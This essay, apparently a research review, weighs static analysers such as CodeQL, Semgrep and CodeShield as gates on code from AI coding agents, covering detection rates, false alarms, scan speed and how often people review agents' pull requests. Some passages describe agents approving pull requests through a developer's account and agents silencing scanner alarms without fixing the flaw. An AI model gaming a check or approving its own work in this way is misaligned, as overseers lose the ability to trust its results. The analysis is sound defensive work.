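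| Per 1,000 programs | CodeQL | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|
| flagged | 198 | 405 |
| correct alarms | 133 | 211 |
| false alarms | 65 | 194 |
| passed | 802 | 595 |
| passed but flawed | 257 | 179 |
| chance that a passed program is flawed | 32% | 30% |

Semgrep flags twice as many programs as CodeQL, but the programs it passes are hardly any safer. A CodeQL alarm raises the chance that a program has a flaw from 39% to 67%, while a pass lowers it by only seven percentage points.

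Firouzi and Ghafari also report that CodeQL agreed with the reviewers 61% of the time and Semgrep 65%, but the tools' recall and precision imply about 68% and 63%. The recall and precision fit the share of programs that each tool flagged, so they are probably right and the agreement rates wrong. Agreement is a poor measure here in any case, since a tool that never raised an alarm would agree with the reviewers 61% of the time.

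The reviewers looked only for the weakness each task was designed to elicit, so some of the false alarms may be real flaws of another type, and some programs labelled secure may not be. Ten answers to the same task also tend to resemble each other, which makes the sample less varied than the same number of unrelated programs would be. GPT-4o is also an old model, and it wrote single snippets, whereas an agent works on a whole project and tests its code.

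Precision also depends on how common flaws are. CodeQL raised a false alarm on about 11% of the secure programs, and Semgrep on about 32%. If only 5% of an agent's changes were flawed and these rates stayed the same, CodeQL would correctly flag 17 of 1,000 changes and wrongly flag about 102, so only one alarm in seven would be correct. For Semgrep it would be one in twelve. Ordinary changes probably cause fewer false alarms than these tasks, most of which involve something risky, so the real figures may be better. But precision measured on a set of programs, 39% of which were flawed, is a poor guide to the precision of a gate that mostly checks harmless changes.

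### When the tools disagree

Running two analysers might seem an easy way to improve on one. For programs that both tools flagged, Firouzi and Ghafari give a recall of 0.30 and a precision of 0.76. Subtracting these from the separate results shows what an alarm from only one tool is worth:

| Flagged by | Programs per 1,000 | Of these, flawed | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| both tools | 154 | 117 | 76% |
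| Semgrep only | 251 | 94 | 37% |
| CodeQL only | 44 | 16 | 36% |
| neither | 551 | 163 | 30% |

About three in four programs flagged by both tools are flawed. A program flagged by only one tool is no more likely to be flawed than one picked at random from the whole set, where 39% of programs are flawed.

Blocking every program that either Semgrep or CodeQL flags would stop 58% of the flawed programs, but half of the 449 alarms would be false. Blocking only the programs that both tools flag would reduce the false alarms to 37 but miss 70% of the flawed programs. Adding CodeQL to a check that already runs Semgrep would catch only 16 more flawed programs per 1,000.

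The tools' results differ even more for C and C++. For *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) gave ten language models 84 prompts and ran three analysers on the resulting code. In the code generated with a plain system prompt, CodeQL reported 37 types of weakness, Snyk Code reported 10, and CodeShield, Meta's tool for checking generated code, reported 3. In the code from Gemini 1.5 Pro, CodeQL found several types of weakness and Snyk Code found none.

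The tools disagree partly because they classify flaws differently. Snyk Code reported 61 heap buffer overflows across all the code and CodeQL reported two, but CodeQL filed many similar problems under other CWE numbers. Shahid and colleagues had no independent labels of the real flaws, so their study can't show which tool was right. The models were also old and mostly small. Still, a conclusion about Gemini's code based on only one of these tools would have depended on which tool was used.

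### Testing the programs instead

In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether alarms help a model write safer code, but first measured how well the alarms matched real flaws. They ran Semgrep and Bandit on Python programs written by three models, looked only at the programs that worked, and counted a program as flagged if either tool raised an alarm.

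The programs came from three benchmarks. SecEvalPlus runs security tests on each solution, BaxBench attacks a running web application, and RiskyPy uses a language model to judge whether an attacker could exploit the program. RiskyPy includes only tasks for which Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a strong model's solution, so it should suit the analysers very well.

The table shows two of the three models. The last column follows from the others by the same arithmetic as before.

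| Benchmark | Model | Recall | Flawed, of all programs | Flawed, of those flagged | Flawed, of those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 4.2% | 62.0% | 75.0% | 61.5% |
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-72B | 5.3% | 81.1% | 80.0% | 81.1% |
| BaxBench | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 32.4% | 41.0% | 38.6% | 42.2% |
| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-72B | 41.5% | 61.2% | 68.0% | 57.1% |
| RiskyPy | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 93.8% | 45.5% | 47.6% | 27.3% |
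| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-72B | 81.0% | 58.0% | 61.2% | 47.6% |

On SecEvalPlus, the analysers missed about 95% of the flawed programs, so a pass was almost no evidence that a program was free of flaws. Many of the weaknesses in that benchmark have no textual pattern that a rule could match.

On BaxBench, DeepSeek's programs were slightly more likely to be exploitable when the analysers passed them than when they flagged them. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the scan results didn't help identify the exploitable programs. The most frequent alarm was for a server that accepts connections from any network address, which the task explicitly requires because otherwise nobody outside the server's container could reach the application.

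Recall was high on RiskyPy, but the analysers flagged 90% of DeepSeek's working programs, so they were unlikely to miss many of the flawed ones. A pass was informative on this benchmark, though the 27.3% in the table is only 6 of 22 programs. The RiskyPy labels are also less certain. Two human experts who judged 50 of the programs agreed with each other on only 66% of them, and the language model agreed with each expert slightly more often.

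Lunghi and colleagues used 225 Semgrep rules without adapting them, and left out CodeQL because it was too slow for the rest of their experiment. The models they used were small or medium-sized and worked without an agent's tools. CodeQL might have done better because it follows data between functions, but this seems unlikely to help with flaws that have no source and no sink.

Semgrep's recall was 54% on the programs that Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers read, but the combined recall of Semgrep and Bandit was about 5% on SecEvalPlus, although both sets of tasks are based on the same annual list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. Recall evidently depends at least as much on the choice of tasks as on the tool, so no single figure for the recall of static analysis would be meaningful.

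### Attacking the programs that passed

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) looked for flaws only in code that the analysers had passed. They ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python files from three collections of security-related code. The tools flagged 701 and passed the other 654. An agent running a small language model then searched the 654 files and listed 394 possible flaws in 235 of them. A second agent wrote attacks for each possible flaw and ran them in an isolated container.

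The attacks succeeded in 83 files and produced partial evidence of an exploitable flaw in 12 more. So 95 of the 654 files (14.5%) had passed both analysers but showed some evidence of such a flaw when run.

This figure could be too low, because the second agent did not attack the 419 files in which the first had found nothing. It could also be too high, because both agents used the same model and no person checked their verdicts. The agents confirmed all 29 suspected flaws in two categories of weak random numbers, where confirming a flaw often meant little more than showing that the program used an ordinary random number generator instead of a cryptographic one.

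The 14.5% is also not an estimate for everyday code, because 88% of the confirmed flaws came from RedCode, a collection of deliberately risky programs. In SecurityEval, a collection of more ordinary programming tasks, the agents confirmed only 2 of 37 suspected flaws. Pourleyli and colleagues think their overall rate leans high for this reason.

### Why analysers miss flaws

The simplest reason an analyser misses a flaw is that it has no rule for it. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, collected 567 Python snippets from seven AI tools, using prompts that invite 12 types of weakness. CodeQL found no instances of six of these types, and it had no query for three of those six. Morkonda and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to look for the six types, and it reported 436 instances, most of them poorly protected passwords or unrestricted file uploads. Without independent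 labels, we can't tell how many of these reports were right, but at least some probably were.

Pourleyli and colleagues also list types of weakness that their agents confirmed but neither analyser reported, including password hashes that are too quick to compute (9 cases) and missing permission checks (6 cases). The tools may still have rules for these types. The most common type on the list, with 15 cases, is one of two categories of weak random numbers, and Bandit did report flaws in the other.

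Analysers also miss flaws when they have a rule but don't recognise the code, as when a company's internal package hides the shell command inside `run()`. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier work on FlowDroid, a well-established taint analyser for Android apps, which missed flaws and raised false alarms because its lists of sources and sinks were fixed. None of the studies in this section counts the misses caused by such wrappers. Agents could well make the problem worse, since they can write a new helper function in seconds where a person might have used a familiar library.

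Sometimes the program contains a faulty check. In one of the GPT-4o programs that Firouzi and Ghafari examined, a regular expression is supposed to restrict redirects to `example.com`. An address that begins with `example.com@evil.com` may still get through, and a browser would treat the part before the `@` as a user name and go to `evil.com`. Neither CodeQL nor Semgrep raised an alarm.

The hardest flaws for taint analysis are checks that aren't there at all. Suppose an agent tidies up the example and deletes the administrator test:

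```python
 5  def export():
 6      name = request.args["name"]
 7      log.info("export requested")
 8      cmd = make_cmd(name)
10      run(cmd)
```

Now anyone can export folders, but no new flow from a source to a sink has appeared. The data takes the same path to the shell as before. In the dependence graph of `export()`, the node for line 9 has gone, and line 10 is now control dependent on ENTRY instead. A taint query follows data, so its result is the same with and without the test:

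| Version of `export()` | What decides whether line 10 runs | Result of the taint query |
|---|---|---|
| original | the administrator test | one alarm |
| test deleted | nothing inside the function | the same alarm |
| name quoted with `shlex.quote()` | the administrator test | no alarm |
| name quoted, test deleted | nothing inside the function | no alarm |

The last two rows are more worrying because, if the project had already fixed its command injection, a gate would report nothing before or after the deletion.

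An analyser could search for the missing control dependence using a rule that every call to `run()` must depend on a test of `user.is_admin`. This rule would catch the deletion, but it would also flag `nightly()`, which runs without a user and needs no such test. Somebody who understands the project would have to specify which calls need the test. This is a serious limitation for code from agents, because many of the flaws in deployed applications were failures of access control or authentication.

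### Why alarms are false

The most detailed evidence on false alarms comes from Java. Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, ran CodeQL on 167 versions of open-source projects, each of which contained a known vulnerability. The ten noisiest queries produced 19,456 alarms that had nothing to do with the known vulnerability, or about 117 per version. Some of these alarms may point to real flaws that nobody has reported yet, so the researchers examined a sample by hand, leaving out anything that looked plausible, until they had 50 false alarms from each query. They then sorted these 500 by cause:

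| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL missed a check or limit | 36.6% | Apache Jena looks a name up in its list of datasets before deleting the folder |
| outsiders can't reach the code | 29.4% | an offline evaluation tool in Apache Tika builds database commands from text |
| only trusted people control the data or see the output | 27.6% | only administrators can use a function in Apache Kylin |
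| CodeQL missed the release of a lock | 5.0% | Apache RocketMQ releases the lock in a `finally` block |
| the sink is harmless | 1.4% | Apache NiFi writes data to an internal stream, not to a web page |

These are shares of the reviewed sample, not of all alarms. Each query contributed 50 cases, although the query that looks for untrusted text in log messages produced 60% of the alarms.

In most of these cases, CodeQL had correctly found the pattern its query describes. In Jena, text from a web request does reach a command that deletes a folder and everything in it. But the program first checks that the name belongs to a registered dataset, builds the path inside a fixed directory and does not follow links. To dismiss the alarm, an analyser would have to determine that these steps together prevent an attacker from choosing the folder.

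In the Kylin case, the reverse of the deleted test, a value from a web request becomes part of a file name, and CodeQL reports the flow. Sajadi and colleagues count the alarm as false because an annotation above the function restricts it to administrators. CodeQL's query takes no account of the annotation, so if someone removed it, CodeQL would presumably report the same flow and raise no new alarm.

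Whether such an alarm is false depends on how much the project trusts its administrators. Applying the same reasoning to the original `export()` would wrongly rule out the attack by malicious link.

Some CodeQL queries do examine a program's checks, but they can mistake ordinary program logic for a weak check. One query looks for security checks that a user's input can bypass. In 48 of its 50 reviewed false alarms, the input affected which part of the program ran next but did not affect any security decision. The same cause accounts for 36 of the 50 false alarms from a query that looks for web requests without protection against forgery.

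All of this code comes from established open-source projects, so the proportions may differ for code written by agents, but similar causes appear in agents' code too. For example, the alarms about network addresses on BaxBench are false because of where the program runs, which an analyser can't determine from the code alone.

### Would a tuned tool do better on a whole project?

Defenders of static analysis can fairly object that most of these tests are artificial. The researchers used the default rule sets, while a company that takes security seriously adds its own sources, sinks and sanitizers and switches off unsuitable rules. Snippets can also omit code that the analyser needs. Given only `make_cmd()` and `run()`, a taint analyser has no source to start from, and it finds the flaw only once it can also read `export()`. A scan of the whole project can also find flaws that arise from several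 separate changes combined.

Whole projects have their own difficulties, though, such as longer flows and missing call edges. The 28-step flow in OpenAPI Generator shows that an analyser can overcome them, but one example doesn't show how often this happens.

The Java study tested CodeQL on whole projects. Of the 167 known vulnerabilities, 81 were of a type that one of the ten queries looks for, and CodeQL found 7 of them (8.6%). It found 5 of the 52 path traversal cases, 2 of the 24 cross-site scripting cases (in which an attacker's text runs as code in another user's browser) and none of the other five. A missing rule therefore can't explain the 74 misses.

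This recall is far below the 34% that CodeQL reached on GPT-4o's snippets, but it should be higher if the objection is right. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers chose the ten queries for their many false alarms, not for their ability to find flaws. The vulnerabilities had also all made it into released software, so some easier ones may have been caught earlier, perhaps by a scanner. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that analysers do much better on complete projects.

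More evidence supports tuning, at least for reducing false alarms. Sajadi and colleagues rewrote the ten queries to exclude the patterns they had found, and the new versions removed 409 of the 500 reviewed false alarms (81.8%). But they had designed the changes around those 500 cases. Across the full set of results, the new queries removed only 15.8%.

This is because many of the changes apply to only one project. For example, a new query lists particular functions by name to exclude code that only privileged users can reach, and those names are of no use in another project. The changes also hid some real findings. CodeQL had reported 56 paths that belonged to known vulnerabilities, and the new queries kept 49 of them.

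A team that tunes an analyser to its own project can therefore expect far fewer false alarms, if it keeps reviewing them and updating the queries. Coding agents could take over some of this work. Sajadi and colleagues gave Codex and Claude Code 50 new false alarms and asked them to adapt the query that raised each one. Codex succeeded 28 times and Claude Code 31 times when they had the researchers' rewritten queries as templates. Without the templates, each succeeded 14 times. A new query counted as a success if it compiled and no longer raised the false alarm, so a query that finds nothing would also have passed.

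This tuning only removed alarms, so it could not have improved recall. Finding more of the 81 vulnerabilities would have required new sources, sinks and library models, which Sajadi and colleagues did not try to add. None of the other studies here tuned an analyser to a project written by agents and then counted the flaws it still missed. The claim that a well-tuned analyser would find many more flaws is therefore plausible but untested.

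## Can the analysis keep up with large, fast, unreviewed batches?

A coding agent may edit a project dozens of times in one task, so a check that takes minutes can't run after every edit. Even a fast check produces alarms that someone has to deal with. A flaw can also build up across several small changes without being visible in any one of them.

### From milliseconds to minutes

The fastest analysers compare code with a list of patterns. Meta's *CodeShield* describes a scanner of this kind, which typically takes less than 70 milliseconds. By contrast, CodeQL's standard queries took about six minutes on a 10,000-line Go project described in *Incrementalizing Production CodeQL Analyses* (Szabó, 2023). That is roughly 5,000 times as long, but CodeQL analysed the whole project, while CodeShield scans only one piece of a model's output.

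Most of the extra work is deriving facts about the program rather than reading it. For `spree`, an online shop with about 73,000 lines of Ruby, the tables that describe the program had 2.76 million rows on average, and a data-flow analysis derived another 217 million from them. Szabó had switched off a shortcut that normally lets CodeQL stop early, so an ordinary scan would derive fewer rows. In a test by SonarSource (2024), an analyser for C took 48 milliseconds to parse one file from the compression program gzip and 1,984 milliseconds to explore the paths through it.

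At the time of Szabó's study, CodeQL reran its analysis from scratch at every update. GitHub Next's *Incremental CodeQL* points out that a developer who corrected a typo in a comment had to wait the full six minutes for unchanged results. People dislike such waits because they turn to other work in the meantime. Szabó cites a survey by Christakis and Bird in which nearly three quarters of developers said they would not consider an analyser that takes longer than a few minutes.

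An agent can wait longer, but GitHub limits each Copilot session to 59 minutes, which is enough for at most nine six-minute scans, even if the agent does nothing else. The number of agents matters less, because separate machines can scan separate changes. A thousand six-minute scans use 100 hours of machine time, but with enough machines they all finish in six minutes.

### What has to be recomputed after an edit

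An incremental analysis keeps the results of its last run and recomputes only those that an edit may have changed. If an agent rewords the log message on line 7 of the example program, the analyser needs to recheck only `export()`.

Now suppose that the agent repairs `make_cmd()` by adding `shlex.quote()` to line 4. An incremental taint analysis would proceed roughly like this:

1. It analyses `make_cmd()` again and compares the function's new summary with the old one. An untrusted name used to produce an untrusted command, and now it produces a safe one.
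2. Because the summary has changed, the stored results for the callers are out of date, so it analyses `export()` and `nightly()` again.
3. `export()` now passes safe text to `run()`, so the alarm about line 2 disappears.
4. Neither caller returns the command to a function further up, so the work stops there.

If the summary had stayed the same, the analyser could have stopped after the first step. *VeriFly* (2021) describes an analyser that stores its results with a record of their dependencies and propagates a change only where necessary. SonarSource's prototype uses a fingerprint of the code, the functions it calls and the types it uses to decide what it can reuse. After an edit that changed only comments and spacing, path exploration fell from two seconds to 42 milliseconds.

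An edit to a helper function that half the project calls can be slow to analyse. If the function's summary changes, the analyser has to revisit every caller, and then the callers of any function whose own summary changes as a result. Tracking data across functions and distinguishing between calls to the same function make an analysis more precise, but they also mean that a small edit can require reanalysing much of the project.

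### Incremental CodeQL

To find out how far the effects of real edits spread, Szabó took the latest 1,000 commits (saved changes) from each of six Ruby projects and compared CodeQL's tables before and after each one. At first, an average commit to `spree` changed 4 million rows in tables that held only 2.76 million, because nearly every old row was deleted and replaced with a new one. CodeQL numbered the parts of a program in sequence, so an edit near the beginning renumbered everything after it. After Szabó based the numbers on each part's position in the syntax tree instead, commits of up to 1,000 lines changed no more than about 5% of the analysis results.

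Szabó then built two prototypes, one fully incremental and one that left part of the work to ordinary CodeQL, and tried them on projects of 6,000 and 9,000 lines.

| Version | First run | Memory | Update after a commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully incremental | 66–67 minutes | 71–73 GB | about 15 seconds or less |
| partly incremental | 14–15 minutes | 22–23 GB | less than a minute |
| ordinary CodeQL | about a minute | not given | about a minute, as it starts again |

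The updates were fast, but memory was a constraint because a standard GitHub machine had only 7 GB. Ordinary CodeQL needed only a minute for these small projects, so the speedup was about fourfold. With enough memory, the speedup should be greater for large projects, because the update time grows with the size of the edit rather than the size of the project.

GitHub has since put simpler methods into production. *Incremental security analysis makes CodeQL up to 20% faster in pull requests* (2025) reports tests on more than 8,000 projects, in which the scans that gained most were 58% faster. A later method, overlay analysis, reuses a complete database of the main branch and processes only the files changed in each pull request. GitHub's *Using incremental analysis with the CodeQL CLI* reports that incremental analysis can be up to ten times faster. These are best cases, and the first scan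 of a project still takes the full time.

Overlay analysis also can't use a traced build, in which CodeQL monitors the compiler as it builds the project. It is hard to tell how many flaws CodeQL misses as a result. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026), a study of C and C++ analysers, ran an older CodeQL release with a traced build and a newer one without, but the queries and the engine also changed between the two releases.

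On a pull request, GitHub shows only alarms that involve lines the change added or modified. Suppose `export()` contains the line `name = shlex.quote(name)` and an agent deletes it while tidying up. This reintroduces the command injection, but a deletion adds no lines, and the source and sink are both on lines the agent didn't change. Under the rules in GitHub's documentation, the pull request would show no alarm. A full scan of the main branch could still report the flaw, but only after the merge.

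### CodeShield

Meta built CodeShield to check a model's output as it appears, so the analysis can't take minutes. Meta first released it with its Llama 3 models and later added it to a larger set of safeguards for agents. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta uses this set in production.

CodeShield scans in two tiers. The first checks for suspicious patterns in less than 100 milliseconds. Only code it flags goes on to the second, more thorough tier, which takes about 300 milliseconds on average. In Meta's own use, about 90% of inputs needed only the first tier. At these speeds, scanning would add little delay even for an agent that submits code every few seconds.

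CodeShield's second tier checks only the code that the first tier flags. It can dismiss false alarms, but CodeShield as a whole can't find more flaws than its quick first tier does.

The Cloud Security Alliance reports 96% precision and 79% recall for CodeShield, far better than CodeQL and Semgrep achieved on GPT-4o's programs. The same figures appear in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the Insecure Code Detector, the set of 189 rules behind CodeShield. Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 model outputs by hand for each programming language and compared their labels with the detector's alarms.

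But Bhatt and colleagues had also used the detector to choose the test cases. They ran it on open-source code to find insecure passages, then asked models to continue or recreate those passages, so the outputs were likely to contain the weaknesses that its rules cover. The detector also looks for risky coding habits in general, which is easier than finding flaws that an attacker could exploit. The 79% is probably much too high for other code. In the comparison of three analysers on C and C++ programs, CodeShield reported far fewer types of weakness than CodeQL.

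CodeShield's speed also depends on checking each piece of output mostly by itself. If `run()` is already in the project and an agent adds only `export()`, the new code contains no shell command for a pattern to match.

### How much code agents submit

GitHub counted 110 million pull requests started by agents in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That is more than 3.6 million a day and about six times the number in March. Over the same six months, agents' share of all pull requests rose from 17% to over 40%. The changes may also be larger, since *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that commits made with an agent's help were larger than those by people alone.

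An outside count is much lower. Amplifying (2026) found a visible sign of an agent on 17.8% of a sample of 1,990 recent public pull requests. Both figures may be right, since GitHub can also count private projects, and many agents leave no visible sign. *Who Approved This?* (2026) links 657 of 786 merged pull requests (83.6%) at a financial technology startup to agents. Only 229 carried an explicit mark, so an outsider who relied on marks would have missed nearly two thirds of the agents' pull requests.

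### How much of it people review

Studies disagree widely on how often people review agents' pull requests. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in mid-2025 more than half of the merged pull requests from agents had no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, the usual rate for code written by people. In the sample studied in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71% of agents' pull requests had a recorded review, but in 58% of those cases only other agents had taken part, so people had left a visible review on only about 30% of the total.

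The samples differ, and so do the definitions of "review". Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40% of agents' pull requests, the only person who looked at the code was the developer who had assigned the agent the task, compared with 21.5% for human code. The comparison with human code reverses depending on whether that developer is counted as an independent reviewer or as the author. Someone may also read a change carefully without leaving a record of it.

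The traces can also suggest review where there was none. At the startup in *Who Approved This?*, the lead developer's account approved 86 pull requests in the period with records, and an agent submitted every one of those approvals. The lead may have read the code and told the agent to approve it, but GitHub's record would look the same if nobody had read it.

Even where people review agents' code, they seldom ask for changes. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that 79% of 364 merged pull requests went in with no visible exchange between reviewer and agent and no corrections by the reviewer. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, found that reviews had become faster and more permissive in projects with and without agents, so agents don't account for all of this.

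Much of this evidence predates the sixfold rise between March and September 2026. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a more recent survey of 377 engineers and managers. In that survey, 45% named review as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% worked for organisations that rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey. Still, if people are short of time to read the code, they will also have little time for alarms about it.

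### From changes per day to hours of triage

Suppose a company's agents submit 1,000 changes a day, 5% of which contain a flaw, and the analysers perform as they did on GPT-4o's programs. Suppose also that someone spends ten minutes on each flagged change to decide whether the alarm is real.

| Per day | CodeQL | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|
| flagged changes | 119 | about 330 |
| correctly flagged | 17 | 27 |
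| wrongly flagged | 102 | about 300 |
| hours of triage | 20 | 55 |
| flawed changes that pass | 33 | 23 |

Checking CodeQL's alarms would take two or three people working full-time, and 17 of their 20 hours a day would go on false alarms. Semgrep's alarms would take about seven people. The hours grow in proportion to the number of changes, so a sixfold rise like the one on GitHub would bring CodeQL's total to 120 hours a day.

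The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If CodeQL wrongly flagged only 1% of sound changes instead of 11%, it would raise about 27 alarms a day, and one person could check them in four and a half hours. Tuning the analyser to the project therefore matters more as the volume grows. CodeQL would still miss 33 flaws a day, however much time people spent on the alarms.

When most alarms are false, reviewers may also start to dismiss the real ones, much as the testers who approved commands for Claude Code became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as a session went on.

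Large companies faced a version of this problem before agents existed, and it shaped their choice of tools. According to Szabó, every analyser Google listed in a 2015 account of its practice checked either dependencies or style and simple errors. Such checks need little computation and can run on one file at a time. Facebook did use a deeper analyser, Infer, which looks for memory-handling errors. Infer summarises each function, so after an edit it can recompute the summaries of the changed code and reuse the rest. Neither example offers a ready-made way to run whole-program taint analysis on thousands of changes a day.

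### Flaws that build up over several commits

Agents could have added the example program in two parts. On Monday, an agent adds `run()`, `make_cmd()` and `nightly()`. Bandit flags `shell=True`, and a reviewer correctly dismisses the alarm because the command contains only fixed text. On Thursday, another agent adds `export()`, which reads a name from a web request and calls two existing functions. Thursday's change doesn't look dangerous by itself, and the reviewer has already dismissed Monday's alarm.

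*CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (Majumdar, 2026) collects 15 real vulnerabilities of this kind from open-source Python projects. Each involved about three commits on average, and the time from first to last ranged from 21 days to more than three and a half years. Majumdar ran Semgrep and Bandit on each contributing commit, and then on the whole project as it stood just before the fix. The tools raised a relevant alarm for 2 of the 15 vulnerabilities (13%) when run on individual commits, and for 4 (27%) when run on the whole project.

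Even the two early detections were poor. In one, the alarm was about Python's `eval()`, which runs text as code. Majumdar expects that developers dismissed it because the commits were titled as security fixes. In the other, Bandit flagged a key written into the code but missed the main problem, which was more than 200 addresses that anyone could use without permission.

These percentages need a lot of caution. With only 15 cases, one more detection would have raised the first figure from 13% to 20%. Majumdar, the only annotator, chose only vulnerabilities in which each commit looked harmless on its own, and excluded two candidates because the danger was plain in a single commit. The low detection rate for single commits is therefore partly a result of this selection. The commits also come from projects that grew over months or years, mostly before agents wrote much code. Agents could produce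 a similar series in an afternoon, but how often they do is unknown.

CodeQL might have done better, as Majumdar acknowledges, because it follows data into a project's own wrapper functions. Four of the vulnerabilities passed through such wrappers, such as `exec_cmd()`, and neither Semgrep nor Bandit recognised any of them.

Majumdar argues that even perfect taint analysis of a whole codebase would need a record of earlier commits to find these flows. This seems wrong, because once the last commit is in place, the source and the sink are both in the current code, and an analyser doesn't need to know when each arrived. Such a record could help in other ways, for example by letting the analyser reopen Monday's alarm when Thursday's change gives `run()` a new caller. Majumdar's tool, which keeps a graph of the project from one commit to the next, found three of the five vulnerabilities it was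 tried on.

Scanning the merged program solves the problem of vulnerabilities whose parts are scattered across commits, but it added only two detections to Majumdar's total, and 11 of the 15 vulnerabilities remained undetected. Three of the 15 consisted of a missing check, which is absent from the merged program as well as from each commit.

The timing of the scan matters too. If one agent adds a wrapper and another adds a web handler that calls it, separate scans of each change against the old main branch can both pass, because only a scan of the two changes together can find the data flow through both. When many agents work in parallel, a gate would have to test each change against everything merged before it, or scan the main branch again before deployment.

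### What a scan of unfinished code loses

Checking earlier would save an agent from building on a mistake, but the analyser would have less code to analyse. If `export()` calls `make_cmd()` and `make_cmd()` hasn't been written yet, the analyser has to guess whether untrusted text passes through the call. Some half-written files don't parse, which is one reason the Insecure Code Detector relies partly on plain text patterns.

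*Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis* (2024) measured how much accuracy static analysis loses on incomplete code. For command injection, it found 6.3% of the flaws, and 40% of its alarms were correct. For null pointer errors, in which a program uses an address that points to nothing, every alarm was correct, but it found only 1.4% of the errors. An agent that scanned its code before finishing it would nearly always get a clean result, even if the code was unsafe.

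## What happens when the agent is given the scanner's findings?

Since people can't check thousands of alarms a day, an obvious alternative is to give the alarms to the agent and let it repair its own code. GitHub's check on Copilot's pull requests works this way. The basic loop has four steps:

1. The agent writes a program.
2. The analyser scans it.
3. The software around the agent adds any alarms to the agent's prompt.
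4. The agent revises the program, and the loop returns to step 2 until no alarms remain or the agent runs out of rounds.

The loop stops when the alarms have gone, which may happen without a repair. Suppose a simple scanner flags `shell=True` on line 2 of the example program. The agent could respond in several ways:

| Revision | Alarm | Command injection | Does the program still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
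| pass `tar` and its arguments as a list, without a shell | gone | gone | yes |
| write `subprocess.run(["sh", "-c", cmd])` | gone | still there | yes |
| delete the call on line 2 | gone | gone | no |
| add `shlex.quote()` on line 8 | still there | gone | yes |

Any of the first three revisions ends the loop, although only one of them, the list of arguments, is a good repair. Quoting the name is also a good repair, but the loop continues because the scanner checks only for the pattern on line 2. A taint analyser could recognise the quoting, but it wouldn't detect that deleting the call breaks the program.

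### Scanning each line as the model writes it

Lunghi and colleagues, who compared analysers' alarms with real flaws on three benchmarks, also tested several ways of using the alarms. One existing method, FDSP, starts once the program is complete. A language model turns Bandit's report into several possible fixes, tries each one and repeats the process until Bandit finds nothing. In another, PromSec, a neural network alters a graph of the program, and a language model rewrites the code to match without seeing Bandit's report. Bandit's results determine when the process stops. The control was Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own program without an analyser.

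Lunghi and colleagues also designed two methods that intervene earlier, by running Semgrep each time the model finishes a line, provided the code so far parses. In the first, Steering, an alarm interrupts the model, and the surrounding software deletes the flagged line and everything after it. The software then adds the alarm and a recommended fix to the prompt, and the model continues. If the same alarm comes back, the model starts writing the program again from the beginning, because an earlier choice, such as importing a particular library, may have led it to repeat the mistake. The software allows five rollbacks per program. The second method, Comment, goes back to the start of the current block and puts the warning in the code as a comment.

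In the example, Steering would remove line 2 before the model had written any function that depends on `run()`. Repairing the finished program could require changing both callers of `run()` as well.

The methods worked best for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, the benchmark whose tasks suit the analysers best:

| Method | Works and is secure | Works | Output tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no feedback | 52.5% | 96.3% | 1× | 1× |
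| Comment | 45.7% | 81.3% | 1.9× | 5.4× |
| Steering | 64.4% | 82.2% | 1.7× | 9.6× |
| FDSP | 66.2% | 77.6% | 9.8× | 8.0× |
| Self-Refine, no analyser | 63.5% | 89.5% | 18.3× | 18.0× |
| PromSec | 44.7% | 77.6% | 24.1× | 23.3× |

Steering raised the share of programs that were both working and secure by 11.9 percentage points, but Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own code without an analyser, raised it by 11.0. On this evidence, the main benefit of the analyser is that it saves tokens, since Steering used less than a tenth as many as Self-Refine. Steering took longer than its token count would lead one to expect, because the software ran Semgrep after every line and restarted the model after every alarm. It still took only about 19 seconds per program, which is 9.6 times the two seconds the model needed without feedback.

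With each of the five methods, fewer programs worked than with no feedback. With Steering, the share of programs the judge rated safe rose from 54.3% to 77.6%, but the share that worked fell by 14 percentage points, which offset part of the improvement.

### Where feedback didn't help

The other two models, both from the older Qwen2.5 family, didn't significantly improve on any benchmark with any method. DeepSeek's gains didn't carry over to the other benchmarks. On SecEvalPlus, where the analysers miss nearly all the flawed programs, Steering raised DeepSeek's share of programs that both worked and were secure from 31.4% to 34.8%, though the increase could be due to chance. On BaxBench, Steering lowered that share from 38.9% to 28.6%, and FDSP lowered it to 2.4%.

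The type of repair mattered more than the severity of the alarm. One Semgrep rule calls for a small substitution, replacing Python's standard XML parser with a safer one. When this rule interrupted DeepSeek, Steering produced a working and secure program in place of an insecure one in 30 of 99 cases and broke a working program in only two. Removing `eval()` usually means reorganising the code around it. DeepSeek managed this in 21 of 33 cases without breaking anything. The larger Qwen model managed it in 2 of 63 and broke 23 programs.

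When given alarms about `shell=True`, the pattern in the example, all three models broke slightly more programs than they solved. DeepSeek solved 4 of its 45 cases and broke 5. The counts are small, and several cases come from the same task, but the results suggest that even a common repair can be difficult if it changes how a program builds its commands.

### Overcompliance

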